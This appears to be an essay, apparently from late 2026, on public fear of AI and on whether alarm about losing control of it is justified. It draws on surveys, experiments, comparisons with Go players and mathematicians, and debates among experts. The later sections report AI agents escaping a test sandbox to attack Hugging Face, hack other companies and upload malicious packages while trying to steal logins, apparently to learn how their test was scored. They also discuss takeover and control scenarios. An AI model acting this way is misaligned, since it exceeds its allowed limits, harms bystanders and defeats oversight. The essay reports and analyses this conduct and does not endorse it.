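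Jo defines AI anxiety as fear and stress that stem from too little understanding of AI or too little control over its effects. This definition assumes that lost control can cause the anxiety, which makes it harder to test whether it does. If a questionnaire counts worry about losing control as part of AI anxiety, people who feel they have lost control will score higher almost automatically.

In a review, Jo divides AI anxiety into five kinds, one of which combines sociotechnical distrust and loss of control. The others concern keeping up with the technology, losing one's job or role, the boundary between humans and machines, and catastrophe. Jo stresses that AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis and that there is little evidence that it causes mental illness. In one study of 217 Romanian adults, stress about AI accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms. This could be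 because the stress caused the symptoms or because anxious people find AI more stressful. Jo also tells doctors to check whether a patient's fear is realistic before treating it as a symptom. For example, a translator who worries about losing work to AI may be right.

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* that 96% of 300 people in Saudi Arabia feared death in connection with AI, but their questionnaire was a bad measure of that fear. They had put a phrase about recent developments in AI in front of every statement in an existing questionnaire about death, guilt and the meaning of life. People who were anxious about death anyway would presumably have agreed with or without the phrase. Nearly half of the participants (47.7%) said they weren't aware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT, so AI can hardly have been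 the main source of their fear. The participants were also volunteers recruited through social media, and half of them were in their twenties.

### Rival explanations

The threat to people's income must explain some of their fear of AI, since jobs are among the public's main worries about it, and Jo notes that people in repetitive or insecure work may be especially anxious about being replaced. But it doesn't explain all of the experimental results. In the study by Hou and colleagues, articles about catastrophe gave people a much more negative view of AI's effect on society but left their views about AI replacing human workers almost unchanged. The British readers who felt a loss of control had been reading about tax and bail decisions, not about their own jobs.

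Economic fear is hard to treat as a completely separate, competing explanation, because losing your job to a machine is a way of losing control over your own life. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare people whose incomes AI threatens with people whose incomes are safe, and see whether both groups fear an AI that nobody can stop.

Distrust of companies is a stronger rival explanation, and Zhao and colleagues tested it in the same experiments that varied autonomy. Some participants read that the AI worked in the interests of its users, and others that it worked in the interests of the app's developers or the bank. Zhao and colleagues use "interdependence" to mean a match between the interests of an AI and its users, not people's dependence on AI. The table shows the average perceived threat to society on a scale from 1 to 7.

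| Experiment | AI needs users' input | AI works without it | AI serves users | AI serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, United States | 2.66 | 3.31 | 2.82 | 3.16 |
| Banking chatbot, United States | 2.98 | 3.19 | 2.80 | 3.35 |
| Shopping app, United States and China | 2.76 | 3.24 | 2.51 | 3.48 |

The AI's autonomy made more difference than whose side it was on in the first experiment, but less in the other two. In the third experiment, much of the effect of whose side the AI was on probably came from the Chinese participants. Zhao and colleagues don't give average threat separately for each country, but Chinese participants' belief in conspiracies depended far more on whose interests the AI served than Americans' did.

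The two causes also overlap. In the first experiment, people who read that ShopWise worked without instructions thought it was less likely to be on their side. A customer may fear an AI because her bank controls it or because nobody does, and researchers can't tell which from a questionnaire that only mentions "control".

Some people may simply be more fearful than others. Tan and colleagues studied 162 pairs of twins in Beijing, aged 25 to 35. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in their attitudes, genes probably explain some of the differences between people. The researchers concluded that negative attitudes towards AI are partly inherited. They also found that people who are quick to feel exploited tend to be more afraid of robots, and that some of the same genetic influences contribute to both.

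A disposition of this kind could make a person feel both powerless and afraid of AI, without either feeling causing the other. But 162 pairs is a small sample for a twin study, so any estimate of how much is inherited will be rough. And genes can't explain changes over a few years, such as the rise in concern among young Americans.

The last rival explanation is that people fear AI because they have judged the evidence soundly. A machine that nobody can stop is more dangerous than one with a working off switch, so we would expect people to fear it more. The British readers had just learned that they might be unable to challenge AI's decisions, and they showed an ordinary understanding of what they had read when they concluded that they had less control. Slovic also saw wisdom as well as error in the public's view of risk, because ordinary people consider things that experts' death counts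 leave out.

Sound judgement can't fully explain fear of AI, because people often don't have the evidence to judge. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was far better evidence about control than a story about an imaginary office assistant, yet American opinion hardly changed after it. Evidence can explain people's fear only if they have seen it, which is easier to show for laboratory staff than for the public.

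### Is the causal claim proved?

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing the second step, from a sense of lost control to fear. They asked 300 Americans whether AI made important areas of people's lives uncontrollable and how threatened they felt by it. The correlation between lack of control and threat was 0.68 for threat to oneself and 0.55 for threat to society. Differences in felt control therefore went along with about 46% of the variation in personal threat and 30% of the variation in threat to society.

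The correlation may be so strong partly because the questions are similar. One asked people whether AI often made them scared that something was going to happen to them, and another asked whether AI made them feel powerless. Anyone with a generally bad feeling about AI would tend to agree with both. Fear could also cause the sense of lost control, since frightened people may feel that they can't influence anything. Very few participants felt a lack of control at all, and the average score for it was 1.99 out of 7, where 1 means "not at all".

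People who thought AI was highly autonomous were only slightly more likely to feel that their lives were out of control (a correlation of 0.16). Zhao and colleagues also tested which feelings might explain the link between seeing AI as autonomous and believing in conspiracies. A sense of threat to society explained more than three times as much of the link as lack of control, whose effect was barely significant. So autonomous AI may worry people mostly for reasons other than a sense of lost control.

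But Zhao and colleagues asked only about control over one's own life. Someone can feel in control of her own life and still believe that nobody can steer AI, or that a few companies have too much say over it. If those beliefs cause most of the fear, the survey would have missed that. Wuttke and colleagues did ask about a country's control over its decisions, but not about fear.

The missing experiment would vary how much control people have while keeping the AI the same. Researchers could give two groups of programmers an identical agent for a month, let only one group stop it and undo its work whenever they liked, then ask both groups how much they feared it and AI in general. Pauketat and colleagues mention research in which feeling in control of chatbots that respond to emotions increased people's trust in them. This supports the theory somewhat, although people may trust one chatbot and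 still fear AI.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest conclusion is that a sense of lost control is one likely cause of fear among several, and that nobody has measured how much it contributes.

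## How do people imagine living with machines more capable than themselves?

People mostly imagine living with more capable machines by comparing it to relationships they already know, such as those between owner and pet or mother and child. In most of these comparisons the machine holds the power, so people's fate depends on whether it has a reason to be kind. Go players, many programmers and, in 2026, mathematicians have already seen machines overtake them at their life's work. They describe grief, adaptation and sometimes delight.

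### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at Cambridge, looked at about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and in 2019 sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, explains the pairs and reports how the British public reacted to them.

The hope of immortality is that AI will keep people healthy, and perhaps alive for ever. The matching fear is inhumanity, that someone who replaces each failing part of her body with a machine may survive but no longer be herself. A story about the philosopher René Descartes, probably invented, contains both. In the version told by Brewminate, a history website, Descartes had a clockwork copy made of his dead daughter and took it to sea in a casket. When the copy sat up to greet the sailors, they threw it overboard.

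One hope is ease, or freedom from drudgery, and the corresponding fear is obsolescence, or being put out of work. Which of these happens depends largely on who owns the machine. A payroll programmer who owned the agents that do her job could take the afternoon off, but because her employer owns them, she loses her salary.

Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy people's desires, for example as a perfect companion. The corresponding fear is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. Some people say this is already happening to them. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examined 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about AI's dangers and one about chatbot addiction. The largest category it lists, about 15% of the classified posts, concerned addiction, dependency and chatbots displacing relationships.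 People join such forums because they have a problem, so the study can't show how common the problem is. A widower told YouGov in April 2026 that he had used Google's Gemini as a kind of therapy after his wife's death and was pleasantly surprised by it.

Dominance is the hope that AI will give one's own side power over others, and uprising is the fear that it will turn on its owners. Amadori and colleagues find the same split among today's experts. Some expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest, and others expect superintelligence to escape everyone's control. The two groups largely agree on how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators can control it.

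In a lecture, Dihal explains that the hopes are unstable because a machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil them, and those qualities would also let it refuse. This explains the fear of uprising well, since a system clever enough to outwit any enemy might outwit its owner. It doesn't explain the fears of obsolescence and alienation, which don't depend on disobedience. A machine that does everything people ask can make them redundant, and one that is a perfect friend can make other friends seem tiresome.

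The four pairs come from English-language Western works, and people from other cultures may hope for different things. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* reexamines the pairs with attention to gender. Its title plays on a 1938 story, evidently written to gratify men, in which a man marries a perfect robot wife.

### How the British public reacted

Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people online, weighted to represent the British population. Those who had heard of AI rated eight one-sentence stories from 1 to 10, once for how concerned or excited they felt and once for how likely they thought the story was. The table counts only ratings of 1–3 and 8–10, so many people fall in neither column.

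| Story | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Two of the four hopes worried more people than they excited. The gratification story, about a perfect friend who is always there to listen, concerned nearly three times as many people as it excited. Cave and colleagues conclude that people saw something to fear in the hope itself, but some may simply have disliked the idea of a computer friend.

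The wording of the stories limits what the figures can show about particular fears. The uprising story described only the possibility of computers becoming more powerful than people, so a respondent could be concerned without expecting to die. The obsolescence story covered relationships as well as jobs, which made it overlap with alienation. Cave and colleagues admit this was an oversight.

In a survey published in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, about 62% of respondents didn't feel able to influence how AI develops. Asked why, one wrote "Who is going to ask me?", and another thought governments were too weak to control the people building it. The public's feeling that it has no control over AI development is therefore older than the systems that now alarm it.

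### Gorillas, pets and parents

Researchers who expect machines to surpass people use their own comparisons. Each includes an assumption about who would hold power and why the stronger side would treat the weaker side well.

| Comparison | Who holds power | Why the stronger side might be kind | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | AI | It might value wildlife, as some people do | Whatever space AI doesn't want |
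| Pets | AI | Usefulness or affection | Comfort, but few choices |
| A new species | AI | No reason once it can manage alone | Perhaps nothing |
| A child supervising an adult | The child on paper, the adult in practice | Good character, or fear of being caught | Formal authority |
| A mother and baby | AI, though the baby influences it | An instinct to care | Safety and room to grow |
| A tool | Its user | It has no wishes of its own | The decisions |
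| A partner | Both | Each needs the other | A share of the decisions |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Institutions serve people they depend on | Legal rights, and possibly wealth |

Stuart Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. Few people wish gorillas harm, but gorillas survive only where people let them, because humans are cleverer and want the land. The comparison shows how a machine could endanger people without hating them. But gorillas didn't build humans, so they had no chance to choose our goals or test us before letting us loose, whereas AI developers have some chance to do both.

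Butler imagined machines keeping humans as people keep horses and dogs. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* quotes a passage in which he expected the machines to treat us kindly because they would depend on us. The history of horses makes this less comforting. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them. Dogs have done better because people like their company, but people and dogs are both social mammals with thousands of years of shared history, and nobody knows whether a machine would enjoy human company.

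Daniel Kokotajlo compares advanced AI to a new species that outcompetes ours. In the darker of the two endings to *AI 2027*, the machines cooperate with people until they can run the economy themselves, then kill nearly everyone because people are in the way. They keep some engineered humanlike creatures, which resemble us about as much as corgis resemble wolves. The comparison to a species partly fails because natural selection favours whatever reproduces, while companies keep the models that customers find useful and obedient, which is more like breeding dogs. It would fit much better if AI systems began to copy themselves without permission, or if the models that survived were those best at seeming obedient.

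Geoffrey Irving compares people overseeing advanced AI to a child supervising an adult. In a 2021 essay, Ajeya Cotra makes a similar comparison to an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want only to please the child, and some want the company for themselves. All of them will give good answers at the interview, and the child doesn't know enough to tell them apart. Unlike the child, developers can run a candidate thousands of times in different situations and look at its internal workings. In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed making two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The judge might recognize a flaw that one system points out even if she could never have found it herself.

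Hinton's comparison is the most hopeful. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI maternal instincts, because a baby has great influence over a far more capable mother. Two years earlier, he had compared AI to the baby instead, using one who keeps dropping his spoon to illustrate how AI might seek control. Evolution gave mothers these instincts, but nobody knows how to put them into a machine or check that they are there. A loving mother also makes most of her baby's decisions, and this is tolerable because he will grow up. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist, rejected Hinton's comparison and called for AI that protects human dignity and people's ability to act for themselves.

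Many ordinary people want something closer to a tool. One man told YouGov that tools extend what people can do "without taking away human judgment", whereas a replacement removes accountability. Treating AI as a tool works as long as the user can judge the result. A partnership requires each side to contribute something, which people may not always be able to do. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, people working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but today a human partner adds little.

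Gradual disempowerment is the only one of these scenarios in which no stronger party decides how to treat people. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs, described something similar in his manifesto. In the passage quoted in Singularity Weblog's *The AI Story*, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions are too complex for any human to make. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more about economics and politics than complexity. Retired people in rich democracies are an obvious counterexample, since they do little paid work but keep considerable power through votes and property. But their position depends on institutions that working people built and still pay for, and it's uncertain whether those institutions would last if hardly anyone worked.

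### Go players after 2016

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest Go players in history, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019 and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later told the New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as a kind of art, and he thought people had lost much of their awe at creativity since AI arrived.

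Other players adapted. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost all five of his formal games to AlphaGo in 2015, then advised its developers and said that playing against it had improved his game. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than five million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, and found that players' moves became better and more original after such programs appeared. Shin Jin-seo, a later Korean world number one, plays so much like a program that fans call him "Shintelligence".

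A machine can be far better than people at a task and still have weaknesses that they can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by using a trick that other software had found.

Go players have a protection that most workers lack, because tournament rules exclude computers and spectators want to see two people compete. A professional can still earn a living at a game that machines play better, but Lee lost his belief that the best Go in the world was human.

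### Mathematicians in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, the work took six weeks and the full proof would fill over 250,000 pages. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step.

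The next day, the organizations around Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and found it correct.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
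3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he proved matches Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the file.

Having computers check a computer's work is less circular than it may seem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules, while Claude is a statistical system, and that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others. The result is therefore about as well verified as a proof that nobody has read can be. This is encouraging for Irving's child, since a simple program that people understand has checked work far beyond any person's ability to read, though few other tasks have such exact rules.

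Formal recognition will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that the institute still listed the problem as unsolved in late November. Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, which the communities' certificate doesn't mention.

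Other results from 2026 are in varying states:

- In August a research version of Claude made an advance on the distribution of primes. Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed, but stressed that it was not progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself.
- In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Smithsonian magazine reports that OpenAI said it had checked the work in Lean. Many people find it credible, but it has no formal recognition, and mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit.
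- In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, which sets it apart from other recent ones.
- Also in October, OpenAI posted hundreds of solutions to open problems, and confirming them could take some time.

Alpöge's account mixes loss with awe. Engadget quotes him as saying that the problem had been a "sacred object" to him since childhood. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he described its solution as the loss of a guiding light. He had steered Claude towards an early idea, but near the end, he said, it "flew, and danced, and sparkled" ahead of him. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and had sold shares to the public that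 same week, so he had reasons to stress the wonder. His grief is perhaps easier to believe because it had no such commercial value.

Steven Strogatz of Cornell saw a partnership like that of a skilful jockey and a very fast horse. Others were angry. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who had spent almost 12 years on his own proof without AI. Masullo's unfinished 900-page draft came out the same day, and mathematicians are still reading it. He called its imperfections a testament to the human being who had worked on it throughout.

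The dispute is partly about what mathematics is for. In March Terence Tao had said that people prize such problems because solving them should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection, as quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. James Maynard of Oxford also distinguishes establishing a theorem from explaining why it is true. If explanation is the goal, mathematicians now have an enormous amount to do. But Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, drawing on the Washington Post, describes a field unsure how to continue without the problems that guided it, and a future model may be better at explaining too.

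### Programmers

Programmers facing the same change have worried more about pay. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. That month Anthropic published a study of its own staff, based on 53 interviews and a survey of 132 engineers and researchers. Some enjoyed taking on work outside their speciality. One had thought they enjoyed writing code, but realized they enjoyed what the code made possible. Others felt that they came to work each day to make themselves unnecessary, missed the craft, or feared that their skills were fading.

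These people build the product they were describing, so they may be keener on it and more exposed to it than programmers elsewhere. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial is still a reason not to treat anyone's impression of being surpassed or helped by AI as a measurement.

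An employer who buys software does not care whether a human wrote it. Programmers who still love the craft can practise it at weekends, as people still make furniture by hand, but they may not be able to make a living from it. They can therefore lose status and income together, whereas Lee Sedol could have gone on playing Go for money.

None of these people had a machine ruling over them. AlphaGo stopped when its operators stopped it, and Alpöge chose which problem Claude should work on. Their experience is good evidence of how it feels to be outdone at one's life's work, but little evidence of what it would be like to live under a machine that is better at nearly everything and has its own aims.

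### Friendlier machines in East Asia

Japan's best-known fictional robots, Astro Boy and the robotic cat Doraemon, are children's heroes, and commentators often infer that East Asians fear AI less. Some evidence supports this. Cave and colleagues, citing workshops held for the Royal Society, note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. In Pew's 25-country comparison, 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans. South Koreans had watched their own champion lose to AlphaGo, and their government responded within days by promising about a trillion won for AI research.

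In a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked people in several countries about robots. They expected the Japanese to be especially positive, but they weren't, and the Americans were the least negative. Evidently, people can like a cartoon robot and still worry about what real ones will do to society.

The difference may lie in what people want from AI. Xiao Ge and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it. Someone who wants a connection may not see a machine's independence as a loss. This fits experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which Chinese participants reacted more strongly than Americans to whose interests an AI served.

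Friendlier images and lower fear seem to go together in South Korea, but we can't tell whether the images reduce the fear. Trust in government and recent economic growth also differ between countries, and ageing societies that are short of workers have practical reasons to welcome machines.

### Fear of death and fear of being unnecessary

People have feared being wiped out or replaced by machines for as long as they have had computers. Newspapers of the 1940s, quoted by Oxford University Press (2018), warned that humans might become extinct as "victims of their own brain products", and that thinking machines would make many essential people redundant and leave the rest pushing buttons.

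The two fears need different remedies. A reliable off switch would help someone who is afraid of being killed, but not a translator whose clients prefer the machine. A generous income would help the translator pay her rent, but it might not restore her sense of being needed. Hofstadter and Lee both felt diminished in this last way.

More people mention becoming unnecessary than mention catastrophe, but those who fear catastrophe seem to dwell on it. In YouGov's interviews with 1,184 Americans in April 2026, 29% raised work and the economy and 20% raised long-term existential risk. Those who raised existential risk returned to it nearly six times on average, in conversations of at most 12 turns, and people spoke of it more negatively than any other subject. All the respondents had agreed to be interviewed by an AI system, so the sample probably left out some of the people most hostile to AI.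 The existential risk category also included shifts in power, so not all of the 20% were talking about death.

Butler's humans were safe because the machines needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues think governments and companies treat people well for much the same reason. If they are right, people who worry about becoming useless may have reason to fear for their safety as well as their pride. But people also care for babies, pets and the very old without needing anything from them, and Hinton's proposal depends on building that kind of kindness into machines.

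## Is the alarm justified?

The events of 2026 give good reason to treat loss of control as a serious danger, but not to predict that it will happen, especially within a year or two. The case for alarm has several steps, and the year's evidence supports some much better than others. Critics attack different steps, so a good reply to one critic may not answer another. Some critics also dismiss the fear by tracing it to films, religion or business interests, but this rarely settles whether the danger is real.

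### The argument step by step

Most versions of the alarmed argument have three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will become more capable than people at most intellectual work, including the work of supervising AI.
2. Nobody can yet reliably give such systems the goals that people intend.
3. Competition between companies and between countries prevents developers from waiting until somebody can.
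4. People may therefore lose control of AI.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a stronger claim to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. He said that if people build superintelligence with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". He also cited the 10% median from an AI Impacts survey as the chance that AI "kills us all", but the survey question also covered a permanent loss of power.

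The argument also has to assume that a system with the wrong goals would resist correction and succeed, since it is just a faulty machine if people can switch it off. Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist. Whether it would succeed depends on how far its abilities exceed ours and on what people have connected it to. Timing matters too. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect extinction mainly claim that researchers are not on track to learn how to control a superintelligence before somebody builds one.

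Modest disagreements about each step produce very different overall probabilities. Suppose an alarmed researcher gives the first premise a 70% chance, the second 70% if the first is true, the third 80% if both are true, and the unstated step 30%. These multiply to about 12%. A sceptic who says 30%, 40%, 50% and 5% gets 0.3%, about a fortieth as much, though none of either person's estimates is absurd. Such calculations also leave out gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any system to resist anyone.

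### How the premises fared in 2026

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the first premise because he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that size isn't a single quantity either, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. He cites research in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also sees no good argument that progress will stop just short of the human level, and says Pinker has doubted since 2019 that the models would get much better.

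Alexander is more convincing than Pinker about quantity, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. Many of the year's most impressive results came in mathematics, which needs no laboratory and where a computer can often check the answer. On messier work, Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that agents are still reliable only for short tasks. So machines will probably exceed people at some kinds of intellectual work well before others. This is only partly reassuring, because success at hacking is also easy to check, and hacking is the ability an agent would need most in order to escape.

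The second premise has the best support. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists what companies disclosed after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta's had hacked one. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems attack said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal login details, but OpenAI called the agents' actions benign. Even if they were benign, three companies had failed to keep their agents within their intended limits.

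Evidence on competition is mixed. OpenAI paused some of its training after the summer, and the heads of rival laboratories called for a slower pace, so competition doesn't rule out every delay. But Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a "tech right" that opposes regulation because China might overtake the United States, and Jensen Huang has become a leading opponent of a slowdown. Unlike the other two premises, the premise about competition is about what people choose to do, and many of the people who state it hope to make it false.

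The unstated step has the least support. OpenAI contained its agents once it noticed them, and The Nation says they showed no superhuman intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, nevertheless wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can measure the distance to an event that has never happened, so the percentage only expresses how shaken she was. Her reasoning is more useful. These agents left tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing, and she doubts that later agents will be so easy to read.

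### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor reject the first premise as alarmed people usually mean it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but slowly. They argue that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them each happen on a separate timescale. A laboratory may produce a better model in months, but a hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers before using it. They conclude that transformation on that scale takes decades, which leaves time to notice problems and correct them.

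Narayanan and Kapoor also think that keeping control requires no technical breakthrough in alignment. They foresee organizations staying in control, with controlling AI becoming a growing part of people's work. A bank doesn't need to know that every clerk is honest, because it limits what each clerk can do and has others check the accounts. The payroll company could treat its coding agent the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They warn that drastic measures against it would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

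The best reply concerns AI research itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make today's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. A laboratory that uses its own agents for research doesn't have to persuade outside institutions, such as hospitals, to adopt them. The reports on research speed at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this kind of adoption is going faster than most, although a modest acceleration in research is still far from runaway self-improvement. The July attack also didn't depend on adoption, because the agents reached Hugging Face from inside a company's test.

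The bank comparison is also imperfect. Limits and audits work on clerks partly because auditors understand the accounts at least as well as the clerks do, and partly because few clerks can persuade 700 colleagues to join a break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods are probably the right ones for today's agents, and OpenAI would have done better in July if it had applied them properly. They offer less assurance about systems that outthink the people checking them, so the case for alarm depends heavily on whether such systems are coming.

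One argument for alarm compares the consequences of each side being wrong. Treating a normal technology as a mortal danger could delay medical and economic progress by years, while ignoring a real danger might do permanent harm. This argument works only if the probability of disaster is reasonably high, because anyone can claim that anything might end the world.

### Forecasts without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone knows this probability. They wrote that forecasters of AI catastrophe "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's. People quoted the remark widely in September 2026, but it comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They reissued the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still)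 too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that estimates had become no more rigorous.

They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail here. An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past superintelligences. Astronomers can combine physics with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third way is judgement, which we normally trust in people who have judged well before.

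A forecaster's good record is weak evidence that they can judge the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the exact probability, and the other does too, except that they never go below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. On one standard scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of having the better score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks enormously and still have an excellent record. Some scoring rules encourage this, because the penalty for giving a probability of zero to something that then happens is unlimited.

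*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends using numbers alongside scenarios and other tools, because numbers let people check who predicts AI progress well. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that applies this idea to smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives. People can observe these and may learn something from them about larger ones. The project's forecasters are AI systems. They put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, though they have no more experience of such an event than anyone else.

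The critique of the forecasts' precision is convincing. A government shouldn't treat 10% as a measurement, or prefer it to 3% because more people said it. But the same ignorance prevents anyone from showing that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the forecasts to an unsupported prediction that aliens will land. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan also likens AI extinction to aliens in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk. The comparison fails because companies are spending billions of dollars to develop advanced AI, and nobody is making a similar effort to bring aliens here.

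Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy rather than probability. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to policies such as banning freely downloadable models because of someone's p(doom). It is much weaker against requiring companies to secure their tests, because the July attack would justify that requirement even if superintelligence were impossible.

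### Would a clever machine want power?

Yann LeCun thinks people alarmed about AI confuse intelligence with ambition. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports his argument that the drive to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. He argues that machines didn't evolve as humans did, and that engineers can build them with the goals and guardrails they choose. Speaking in Seoul on 12 October, he said that progress comes gradually in many separate fields, so an all-powerful AI can't suddenly appear. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

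LeCun is probably right that machines don't inherit a craving for status, but the case for alarm doesn't depend on one, because control is useful for almost any goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so mainly to learn how their test was scored.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said of that attack that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in leaky, badly designed sandboxes (the sealed environments that are supposed to contain a test). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, was equally scathing in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), saying that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own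 volition, but adds that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

All this may be true, but it is less comforting than LeCun and Jordan suggest. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. If attacking a bystander counts as doing what they were asked, Wiener was right to worry about machines that follow the stated purpose. A danger that competent engineers could prevent remains if the companies are not competent, and LeCun himself says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. His comparison with jets depends on safety standards that OpenAI had evidently not met.

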